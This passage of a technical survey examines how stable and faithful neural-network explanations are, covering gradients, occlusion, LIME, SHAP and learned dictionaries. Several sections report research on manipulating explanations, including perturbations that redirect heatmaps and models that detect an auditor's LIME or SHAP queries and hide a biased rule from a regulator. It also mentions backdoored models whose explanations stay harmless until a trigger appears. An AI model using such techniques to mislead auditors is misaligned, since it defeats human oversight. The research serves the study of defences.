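In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) consider the surface formed by all images that a neural network gives the same score as an image *x*. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so changing the image along it leaves the score the same but turns the gradient as sharply as the surface bends. Similarly, a walker who follows a contour line around a hill stays at the same height while the uphill direction keeps turning.

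Let *n* be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two images *p* and *q* on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ *κ* · *d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ *βC* · *d*(*p*, *q*).

Here *κ* is the surface's greatest curvature near *p*, *d* is the distance along the surface, and *C* depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU, where *β* sets the sharpness of the bend. As *β* grows, the units approach true ReLUs, the surface develops kinks, and the bound grows without limit. On a strongly curved surface, *d* can also be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike may be far apart along the surface.

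The theorem gives only an upper limit and does not show that real networks are strongly curved. Dombrowski and colleagues infer the strong curvature from the success of their attacks. The proof covers only plain gradients, although the attacks also worked on other explanation methods. The theorem does suggest a remedy, which is to compute the explanation with smoother activation functions.

### The first attacks

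In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tried to change an image's heatmap without visibly changing the image or altering the predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and limited how much each pixel could change. In most of the reported examples, the limit was 8 brightness levels. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image.

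One of their attacks reduced the importance of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, and another moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible. Both disturbed the heatmaps far more than random noise of the same size, while the network's confidence hardly changed. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the heatmap had moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

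Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the input change that most affects a heatmap with the one that most affects the prediction. For 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the two directions were largely at right angles. A monitor that checks only the network's output could therefore miss an attack on the explanation.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made heatmaps match a picture of their choice. For each of six explainers, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that each heatmap resembled the heatmap of an unrelated photograph. An image of a dog, for example, got the heatmap of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In another demonstration, the heatmap spelled out that the explanation had been manipulated. The main experiments used VGG16, and attacks on three other networks gave comparable results.

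These experiments show that a small change to an ordinary image can produce a very different heatmap, but they do not measure how often such changes would occur in camera images. Both teams used the network's internal workings to search for worst-case changes and could set every pixel freely, whereas changes caused by rain and sensor noise are not selected for their effect on the heatmap.

### Ordinary noise and deliberate attack

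As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels. Even this left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for all three explainers. The overall shape of the heatmaps did not change much, however. A driver might hardly notice the difference, but an engineer who relied on a list of the most important pixels would get a mostly different list.

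Curvature also explains why an attack can do more damage than noise of the same size. For a smooth network, a small input change *δ* alters the gradient by about *Hδ*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can choose the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, while noise spreads over all directions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an attack could change the gradient by up to about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as much as typical noise of the same size. The attack would reach that limit if the gradient changed in only one direction, and would have no advantage if the gradient changed equally fast in every direction.

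For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Huang and colleagues found small input changes that reduced the correlation between the original and new heatmaps to 0.02 on average. The typical probability that a random change of the same maximum size would push the correlation below 0.4 was only about eight in a billion. In their separate experiment on ten CIFAR-10 images, the typical probability was about 45%. A single figure for a whole dataset can therefore be badly misleading.

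Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested attacks and everyday image faults on the same networks. Their attack kept the prediction fixed, changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, and used 100 images per explainer. For comparison, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs or added speckle noise, which comes from sensors and electronics. They measured structural similarity, for which 1 means that two heatmaps look identical and 0 that they look highly dissimilar. The results for ResNet50 on retinal scans were:

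| Explainer | Deliberate attack | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Ordinary faults changed plain and integrated gradients nearly as much as the attack did. Grad-CAM was robust to the faults but not to the attack. For VGG16, whose Grad-CAM weights can change abruptly, similarity under the three faults was lower, at 0.67 to 0.83. This fits the explanation based on the weights, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

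The comparison is limited because the faults were not the same size as the attack, and the images with faults did not have to keep their predicted class. Changed predictions are less of a problem on the retinal scans, where accuracy stayed between 89% and 94%, compared with 95% on clean images. On skin images, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% with JPEG compression and 73% with speckle noise, so some of the heatmaps may have changed because the prediction did. The result also depends on the measure. Repetto and colleagues also compared the heatmaps after blurring them slightly, so that importance moving to a neighbouring pixel counted for less. On this measure, the attack was clearly worse for the plain gradient, which scored 0.62 under attack and 0.71 to 0.80 under the ordinary faults.

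Ordinary noise matters more than adversarial perturbations on a motorway where nobody is trying to deceive the braking system. Noise affects every frame, whereas a pixel pattern that takes hundreds of optimisation steps to find may never occur by chance.

The worst case matters more when someone has a reason to deceive. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews, which platforms use when deciding on refunds. A customer who submits a forged photograph controls every pixel of the file, so the fact that random noise would rarely produce a misleading heatmap offers little assurance. The attacker may also tamper with the model instead of the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes models that give correct predictions and harmless-looking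 explanations until a hidden trigger, a particular pattern, appears in the input. Testing with random noise would be very unlikely to reveal the trigger.

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

The objection that stability scores partly measure the network is also a defence of the explainers. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that each heatmap in their study correctly shows the network's sensitivity at the image it explains, and that the heatmaps differ because the network is fragile. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, also mainly blame the jagged decision boundaries that networks learn. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. In line with this, Yeh and colleagues found that training a digit classifier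 to resist attacks made all the explanations they tested more stable and more faithful by their measures.

For plain gradients, the defence is true by definition, because the explainer computes the derivative correctly. But a correct derivative can still mislead people, who read a heatmap as showing what the decision depended on. In the ripple example, the gradient at *x*₂ = 0 gives both inputs equal importance, although changing *x*₂ can never move the score by more than 0.02. The mistake here is using a plain gradient to answer a question about larger changes.

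A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) weakens the defence further. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. A function defined on this surface can be extended to the whole space with any values for its derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Two networks could therefore agree on every image in the operating domain and still have very different gradients. Each heatmap would be faithful to its own network, but the difference between the heatmaps would not reflect any difference in how the networks behave in the domain. In practice, sensor noise moves images off the surface in many directions, so training on noisy images should constrain the gradients somewhat.

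Many gradient heatmaps look grainy, and the cause is unclear. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, in which case the grain reflects how the network works. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether such noise reflects features of the network or the limits of the method.

When the heatmap changes between consecutive frames but the network's score does not, engineers can alter the image to find out whether the network or the explainer caused the change. Suppose the heatmap marks the lorry's rear in one frame and the crash barrier in the next. Engineers could alter each region in both frames and measure how the score changes. If the score depends on the rear in the first frame and on the barrier in the second, the network is using different evidence and engineers need to examine it. If the score depends on the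 rear in both frames, the second heatmap is wrong and the problem is in the explainer.

Kuturin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two versions of their detector, deleting the regions that each heatmap marked and measuring how far the score fell. The first version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no explainer did measurably better on it than a random heatmap. On the improved version, 12 of 17 explainers beat the random heatmap for edited photographs, and 8 did for fully generated ones. The failures on the first version therefore had much to do with the detector. But no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage even on the improved version, which suggests that the explainer caused those failures. However, signs of forgery are often spread across a whole photograph, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be better suited to compact objects such as lorries.

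## Explanations by masking inputs, and inputs that never occur

Unlike gradients, masking explainers measure the effect of large changes to the input, and an outside auditor can use them without access to the model's internals. However, many of the altered inputs lie outside the operating domain, where nobody has trained or tested the model.

### Occlusion

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, which moves a grey square across the image. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes how to turn the model's outputs into a heatmap. If the score is *p* for the original image and *p*′ with a square in place, every pixel under the square receives the relative drop, 1 − *p*′/*p*. For example, if covering the tail lamps lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the pixels under the square receive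 0.67. The algorithm adds up the drops for pixels that lie under several overlapping squares, then divides the heatmap by its total.

Because the square moves in fixed steps, repeated runs on the same image give the same heatmap, but the heatmap depends on the square's size and contents. The paper *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and, judging by appearance, preferred 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth heatmaps. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values, so repeated runs can differ.

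Occlusion also misses evidence that appears twice. Covering either of the two tail lamps barely lowers the score, although covering both would lower it to zero.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which hides several regions at once. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
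2. Keep a random selection of patches and turn the rest grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its score.
4. Repeat this many times, and give each altered image the weight exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum *w*₀ + Σ *wᵢzᵢ* to the scores, where *zᵢ* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights *wᵢ* are the attribution.

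*Green LIME* (2025) reports that instability between runs has become the most frequent criticism of LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues had described as fairly robust to sampling noise. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a breast cancer classifier, each time drawing 1,000 random samples and asking for the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

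The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on how it divides the image. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a network that classifies scanned documents. The average rank correlation between runs on the same page was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 with a plain grid of 4 × 4 cells. When they combined boxes around the text with a grid, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62 as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10 cells, because LIME had more weights to estimate. The plain 4 × 4 grid was the most stable division but not the most informative. It scored 0.59 on a test that reveals regions in order of importance, while text boxes alone scored 0.76. Dividing pages along their layout also showed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that superpixels often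 hid.

More samples reduce the variation, but each one requires a run of the model. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that limiting these runs is the best way to speed up LIME but makes its explanations less consistent. Zhou and colleagues set the number of samples automatically. Each time LIME selects a feature, their method tests whether the leading candidate would probably be selected again with fresh samples, and draws more if the lead is too small. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions fixing the random seed, which needs no extra model runs. This makes repeated runs of LIME identical but only hides the noise floor, because another seed might have given a different explanation.

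### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the *n* input features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. Feature *i* receives

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over all sets *S* that leave *i* out. Equivalently, one can reveal the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature *i* appears, and average this over every possible order.

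This solves the tail-lamp problem, because both lamps get credit and the attribution changes no more than the input does. With a baseline of zero, the lamps receive 0.505 and 0.495 at (1.00, 0.99), and 0.495 and 0.505 at (0.99, 1.00).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explainer SHAP on this formula. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which is 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features. Their faster version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but weights each subset by

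(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)],

where *s* is the number of visible features and C(*n*, *s*) the number of subsets of that size. With 20 features, a subset that hides only one counts almost 50,000 times as much as one that hides ten. Kernel SHAP draws subsets at random according to these weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains, so two runs can differ.

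Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP replaces the hidden features with a fixed baseline, average values, or values from other data points. Drawing those data points at random adds another source of variation.

### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose that a car has two distance sensors whose readings always agree within the domain, and that a model computes

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 10 · max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂).

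When both sensors read 2, the output is 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley calculation also needs *f*(0, 0) = 0, *f*(0, 2) = 0 and *f*(2, 0) = 22. The scores are

*φ*₁ = ½[(22 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 12,

*φ*₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (2 − 22)] = −10.

The two scores add up to 2, as they should, but suggest that the second sensor strongly lowers the output. In the domain, *f* returns the reading that both sensors share. Both scores depend on *f*(2, 0), but the input (2, 0) never occurs in the domain. LIME gives the same scores if it weights all four inputs equally. Occlusion, which sets one sensor to zero at a time, gives drops of 2 and −20.

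Accuracy tests cannot reveal the problem, because *f* and a model that returns *x*₁ give the same output on all data from the domain. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the general point that a model can match the truth perfectly on realistic data and still receive highly misleading Shapley values.

The scores are correct about *f* itself, because its output would jump to 22 if the second sensor failed and read 0. If the operating domain allows for the failure of one sensor, it includes (2, 0), and the scores point to a real hazard. But if the car stops whenever the sensors disagree, the scores describe behaviour that will never affect a driver.

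Masking often creates impossible combinations from real data too. In a census example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), SHAP can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such combinations lead to a wrong explanation. They generated records with 20 features that normally agreed apart from noise, as redundant sensors do. In 1% of the records, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation had to rank the five deviating features highest. Ordinary Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, because the calculation mixed values from different records and created new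 outliers that the model responded to.

### Models built to fool explainers

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploited this weakness. The researchers imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and has to let a regulator query it. They altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, then trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones. The model applied a biased rule to records the detector classified as real and a harmless rule to the others. The regulator's explainer mostly sends altered records, so it mostly receives the harmless rule's outputs.

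The biased rules used nothing but race or, for the credit data, gender. The harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race, or the loan rate as a share of income. Slack and colleagues measured how often the sensitive feature lost first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model still made the same decision as the biased rule:

| Data | Lost first place, LIME | Lost first place, SHAP | Same decisions, LIME attack | Same decisions, SHAP attack |
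|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

Disguising the model from LIME did not change its decisions, but disguising it from SHAP changed up to a quarter of them, so the deployed model was less biased than intended. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two features. The sensitive feature was no longer ranked as most important for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an attacker would need to know which explainer the regulator uses.

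Those examples used small tables and extreme rules, but an explanation can also miss a bias when the model has no detector. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict people's incomes, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, yet the ordinary Shapley value for sex fell to zero. A developer could add such a penalty in good faith, see the score vanish and wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

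### Filling the gaps with realistic data

The obvious repair is to replace hidden features only with values that fit the visible ones. Ordinary SHAP draws the hidden values from the data without regard to the visible ones. Conditional Shapley values instead use

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X* agrees with *x* on the features in *S*],

the average output over realistic inputs that share the visible features. In the two-sensor example, a reading of 2 from either sensor implies 2 from the other, so *f*(2, 0) never enters the calculation. With a starting value of 0, each sensor receives 1. In Frye and colleagues' experiments, conditional values made far fewer errors on the outliers and gave similar explanations for the two income networks.

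The average is hard to estimate. One can search the data for records that match the visible features exactly, but measured quantities rarely match. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that if every value in a record is unique, all its features receive the same score, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data would cause this for a model of diabetes progression. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count.

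Frye and colleagues tried two other estimates. One uses a generative network trained to produce plausible values for the hidden features, and the other uses a network trained to predict the model's output from partly hidden inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticise both in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The generated samples may not keep the visible features at their actual values, and the prediction network reproduces the exact-match averages if it is flexible enough. Sampling properly from the conditional distribution can take 10 to 100 times as many runs of the model. Yeh, Lee and colleagues also show that an attacker can manipulate conditional values through the model's behaviour in regions with little data. Their alternative takes the density of the data into account for each masked input, which limits the influence of such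 regions.

A different approach avoids artificial inputs by retraining the model without the hidden features. To explain predictions of drug use from ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the features. The scores agreed with the conditional values of the original model. However, each extra feature doubles the number of models. The scores also describe what a newly trained model could learn from the data, which may differ from what the approved model does.

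### Credit for features the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional values are a mistake in principle. Suppose the model is *f* = *x*₁ and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. When both are 2, a zero baseline gives *x*₁ a score of 2 and *x*₂ a score of 0, which is right because the model never uses *x*₂. Conditional values give each a score of 1, because knowing *x*₂ is enough to predict the output. In the diabetes example, Sundararajan and Najmi's model used only three of its ten features, but conditional values gave scores to the other seven as well.

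Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should show what happens when someone changes an input to the program. Changing *x*₁ does not alter the value the program receives for *x*₂, so they would sample the hidden features independently of the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and treated independent sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should instead be defined by independent sampling.

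Frye and colleagues consider the credit given to unused features informative. A model that never receives a person's sex but infers it from other features discriminates just as much as one that is given it directly. Only conditional values reveal this indirect use, though they cannot distinguish it from a harmless correlation.

Conditional and ordinary Shapley values measure different things, and for a car with redundant sensors the difference matters when conditions change. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, describe a model that uses only *x*₂ and an explanation that names only *x*₁. The explanation predicts every output correctly while the two inputs are perfectly correlated, but fails when that correlation breaks. If spray covers one sensor, an engineer needs to know which sensor the model uses. Ordinary Shapley values can show this, provided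 that the replacement readings are ones a wet or failed sensor would produce, but conditional values do not.

### Off-domain inputs in faithfulness tests

Faithfulness tests that delete the highest-scoring features have the same flaw as the explainers they check, because they also run the model on inputs that never occur. For the two sensors, the scores of 12 and −10 imply that hiding the first should lower the output and hiding the second should raise it. In a deletion test, which uses the same impossible input, the output falls to 0 in the first case and rises to 22 in the second, so the explanation passes.

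The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the 10% of each brain recording that an explainer called Dynamask ranked most important. The classifier's performance fell to 0.82 when they replaced the hidden values with averages and to 0.36 when they used zeros. Hiding a random 10% left it at 0.94 either way. The comparison shows that Dynamask had identified important parts of the recordings, but the size of the effect depended mostly on the replacement value.

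Zheng and colleagues also measured how far masked inputs lie from real data. For one set of artificial signals, they compared three simple fillings with TimeX++, their own explainer, which trains a generator to turn each masked signal into a realistic one:

| Filling | Log-likelihood under real data (higher is closer) | KL divergence (lower is closer) | Maximum mean discrepancy (lower is closer) |
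|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Average values | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random values from the data | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ generator | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Filling the masked parts with random values from the data is the least realistic method by two distance measures and the most realistic by the third, so a single measure is weak evidence that masked inputs stay inside the domain. The comparison also lacks a second batch of real signals, which would show how small each distance can get.

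More realistic inputs improved the explanations only modestly. The test signals were artificial, with planted patterns, so the researchers knew which parts an explainer should find. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TimeX++ scored 0.891 on one dataset and 0.759 on another. Without the part of its training that keeps the generated signals close to real data, it scored 0.830 and 0.748.

One risk of using a generator is that it can restore the evidence that the mask removed. If a lorry's tail lamps are masked, the most realistic filling is a pair of tail lamps. The score then barely changes, and the lamps appear unimportant even if the network depends on them.

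## Explanations under new conditions: weather, places and later data

When winter comes, or a car enters a region where nobody collected training data, engineers can only compare explanations from one set of conditions with those from another. If the explanations differ, the cause may be the network, the explainer or the score used to evaluate the explainer.

### Three causes of a changed explanation

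Under new conditions, the network may rely on different features, even with the same weights. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. In the training data, *x*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *x*₂ between 1 and 2, and later the two ranges swap. The outputs keep the same distribution, but with a baseline of zero, the average Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for *x*₁ and falls from 1.5 to 0.5 for *x*₂. The explanations before and after the swap are both correct. Similarly, a network that recognises lorries by their outlines and tail lamps may depend more on the lamps after dark.

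The explainer may also no longer describe the network, especially if the explainer was itself fitted to data. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), researchers trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and then trained a linear model to imitate it. Within that range, the linear model's error was 0.199 higher than the network's 0.519. For the highest tenth of incomes, it was 0.086 lower than the network's 0.927. A close imitation would have shared the network's mistakes, so anyone using the linear model to explain the network at those incomes would have learned more about house prices than about the network.

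Finally, the faithfulness score may be misleading, because most such scores use the network's confidence, which depends on the conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that driving detectors picked out fewer objects in rain and did worst at night, when they missed pedestrians and buses. In a hypothetical example, covering a lorry's rear lowers the detection score from 0.9 to 0.3 on a dry day and from 0.6 to 0.2 in rain. The heatmap seems less faithful in rain because the drop is 0.4 instead of 0.6, although the score falls by two-thirds both times.

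As with consecutive frames, altering parts of the image shows whether the network or the explainer is responsible. To find out whether the score is misleading, engineers also need to score a random explanation:

| Cause | Measured effect of altering each region | Score of a random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on other features | Differs from before, and the new explanation predicts it | Roughly unchanged |
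| The explainer no longer describes the network | Does not match the explanation | Roughly unchanged |
| The faithfulness score is misleading | Matches the explanation as well as before, once scaled by confidence | Changes along with the real explanation's score |

Several causes can act at once. The alterations also have to suit the new conditions, so a patch of dry road is unsuitable in a wet scene.

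Research on text classifiers shows that a rise or fall in an explanation's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random explanation's score changed. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) scored explanations by how far the classifier's confidence fell without the top-ranked words, and by how well those words alone preserved it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, scores were often higher on unfamiliar kinds of text than on familiar ones, but the scores of random word rankings rose too. In one case a random ranking scored 0.27, while three real explainers scored 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27. Only attention weights multiplied by their gradients consistently beat the random ranking. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) later used the same six pairs of datasets and mostly found higher scores on familiar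 text.

### Wildlife cameras and land use

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used about 11,000 animal photographs from automatic cameras at four sites, which differ in background, lighting and viewing angle. They trained a ResNet50 on three sites, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each site. To score a Grad-CAM heatmap, they started from a blurred image, restored the pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and recorded how quickly the network's score for the correct animal recovered. The average heatmap score fell from 0.778 at familiar sites to 0.584 at unseen ones. Two training methods designed to cope with new sites, GroupDRO and IRM, started lower but lost less, ending at 0.597 and 0.520.

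At unseen sites, the heatmaps often marked tree branches as well as the animal, even when the network identified the animal correctly. Integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP also marked branches and ground. This suggests that the network itself had learned to use the background, although all three explainers rely on gradients and could share a fault, a question that covering the branches would have settled. The fall in the score is weaker evidence, because the network classified only 46.1% of the images from unseen sites correctly and Li and colleagues give no score for random heatmaps.

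Li and colleagues also ran a test on a map of the world's land divided into 997,022 cells. A network predicted how much of each cell was built up in 2010 from nine attributes, such as population and terrain. They compared the network's gradients with the explanations of models that experts had checked, using a score of 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The average score fell from 0.535 on familiar regions to −0.113 on regions left out of training. This score measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since the network can work differently from the models the experts checked.

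Regional scores also varied widely around the average, from below −0.8 for Russia and South America to about 0.8 or higher for Africa, East Asia and Oceania. Russia had the least plausible explanations and the smallest prediction error of all nine regions, perhaps because so little of its land is built up. Prediction error therefore did not reveal that the explanations had changed.

### Training for consistent explanations

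Ideally, a network would give the same explanation for an animal wherever it stood, but nobody has photographs of the same animal in the same pose at two sites. Li and colleagues instead take two images *x* and *x*′ of the same kind of animal from different sites and blend them in a random proportion *τ*. They blend the two explanations in the same proportion and train the network so that the explanation of the blended image matches the blended explanations. With *g* for the explainer and *D* for a measure of difference, training minimises

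prediction error + *λD*[*g*(*τx* + (1 − *τ*)*x*′), *τg*(*x*) + (1 − *τ*)*g*(*x*′)] + *μ*(‖*g*(*x*)‖₁ + ‖*g*(*x*′)‖₁).

The last term penalises the total size of the attributions. Without it, the network could satisfy the matching term by spreading its attributions evenly over every image.

At unseen camera sites, the method raised the fidelity score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. That fidelity score was still well below the 0.778 that ordinary training achieved at familiar sites. For unseen land regions, the method raised the agreement score from −0.113 to 0.471 and reduced the prediction error by 18.5%.

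Li and colleagues also tested the method on everyday photographs, leaving one of four collections out of training. The full method raised fidelity only from 0.758 to 0.772, while accuracy rose from 74.6% to 80.2% and training time from 18 to 33 minutes. When they dropped the matching term and kept only the size penalty, fidelity fell to 0.698 and accuracy to 71.2%. Yet this version had the smallest mismatch between blended images and blended explanations, 0.364 compared with 0.773 for the full method. Like a constant heatmap, an explanation can score well on consistency and still be poor.

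### Is an unseen place inside the domain?

Whether such results count against an approved system depends on how its makers defined the domain. If they defined it as "woodland cameras, by day and by night", it includes new woodland sites, just as approval for motorways covers motorways that nobody filmed for the training data. Misleading heatmaps at a new site are then a defect in a permitted use. If the domain names the four sites, as the geographic limits in SAE's definition would allow, a fifth site is outside it.

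The branches are a good example of what EASA calls a novelty. At the new site, light, distance and animal may all be within their listed ranges, while the unlisted background changes what the network uses. Leaving out one site at a time shows whether the domain needs background as another parameter. The makers can then collect more varied data or restrict the domain.

### Selecting image regions under shift

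Some explainers return a short list of image regions instead of a score for every pixel. They divide the image into patches and repeatedly add the patch that most improves a combined score. This score is higher when the patches match the predicted class, add something new and jointly matter to the output. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, added a measure of the network's uncertainty. They add random noise to the network's weights several times, measure how sensitive the output is to each layer, and compare the result with the pattern for training images. They give less weight to selections that produce an unusual pattern.

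In December 2025 they reported results for a bird classifier, using the insertion score (restoring the selected regions, higher is better) and the deletion score (removing them, lower is better):

| Test images | Insertion, existing method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, existing method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds from the original collection | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
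| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
| Original birds with noise and distortion | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |

The existing method's explanations became much worse under every shift according to the insertion score, but better according to the deletion score. Both scores add up the network's confidence as regions appear or disappear, so a less confident network lowers both even if the explainer picks equally good regions. For birds from the other collection, the insertion score fell by 28% and the deletion score by 37%, so lower confidence could account for much of the change. The comparison doesn't include a baseline of randomly selected regions, which would show how much.

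The new method's gains are small compared with the losses under shift, and they are uneven for object detection. There, blurring, rotating and otherwise altering the images cut the existing method's insertion score from 0.351 to 0.044. The new method scored 0.088 on the altered images, but its deletion scores were worse in most comparisons. Only some of these shifts resemble driving conditions within an approved domain. Noise and blur can occur there, but a bird classifier given images of household objects is outside any sensible domain, and no explanation of its answer could be of much use.

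### How a learned dictionary goes out of date

Learned dictionaries depend on their training data more directly than heatmaps do. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies such dictionaries to single networks that drive from sensor data. These networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so one unit responds to several unrelated things, which a dictionary is meant to separate.

To fit a sparse autoencoder, researchers record the network's activity *h* on many inputs. They then train an encoder, which computes the feature strengths, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions and rebuilds the activity as *ĥ*. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² while keeping most strengths at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the few largest. A transcoder has the same structure, but its encoder takes a layer's input and its decoder rebuilds that layer's output, so it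 describes the layer's computation rather than the recorded activity that a sparse autoencoder describes.

The training error is an average over the recorded activity, so leaving out a direction that was almost unused barely increases it. Suppose the activity has two dimensions, with average squared sizes of 4 and 0.01 by day, and the two values swap at night. A dictionary with room for one direction, fitted to the daytime activity, will learn the first. Its error is 0.01 out of a total of 4.01 by day and 4 out of 4.01 at night, when the explanation leaves out almost all of the network's activity.

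Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generalised this argument in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They compare the *r* directions in which the network is most active under the new conditions with the *r* strongest directions of the dictionary, and call the distance Δ between the two sets the faithfulness gap. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two constant multiples of Δ². In the example, Δ² is 2 and both constants are 1.995, so the avoidable loss is exactly 3.99. Real dictionaries are less restricted; those in the study had 32 times as many directions as the activity had dimensions. The gap therefore means that the dictionary emphasises the wrong directions, though it may still be able to represent the right ones.

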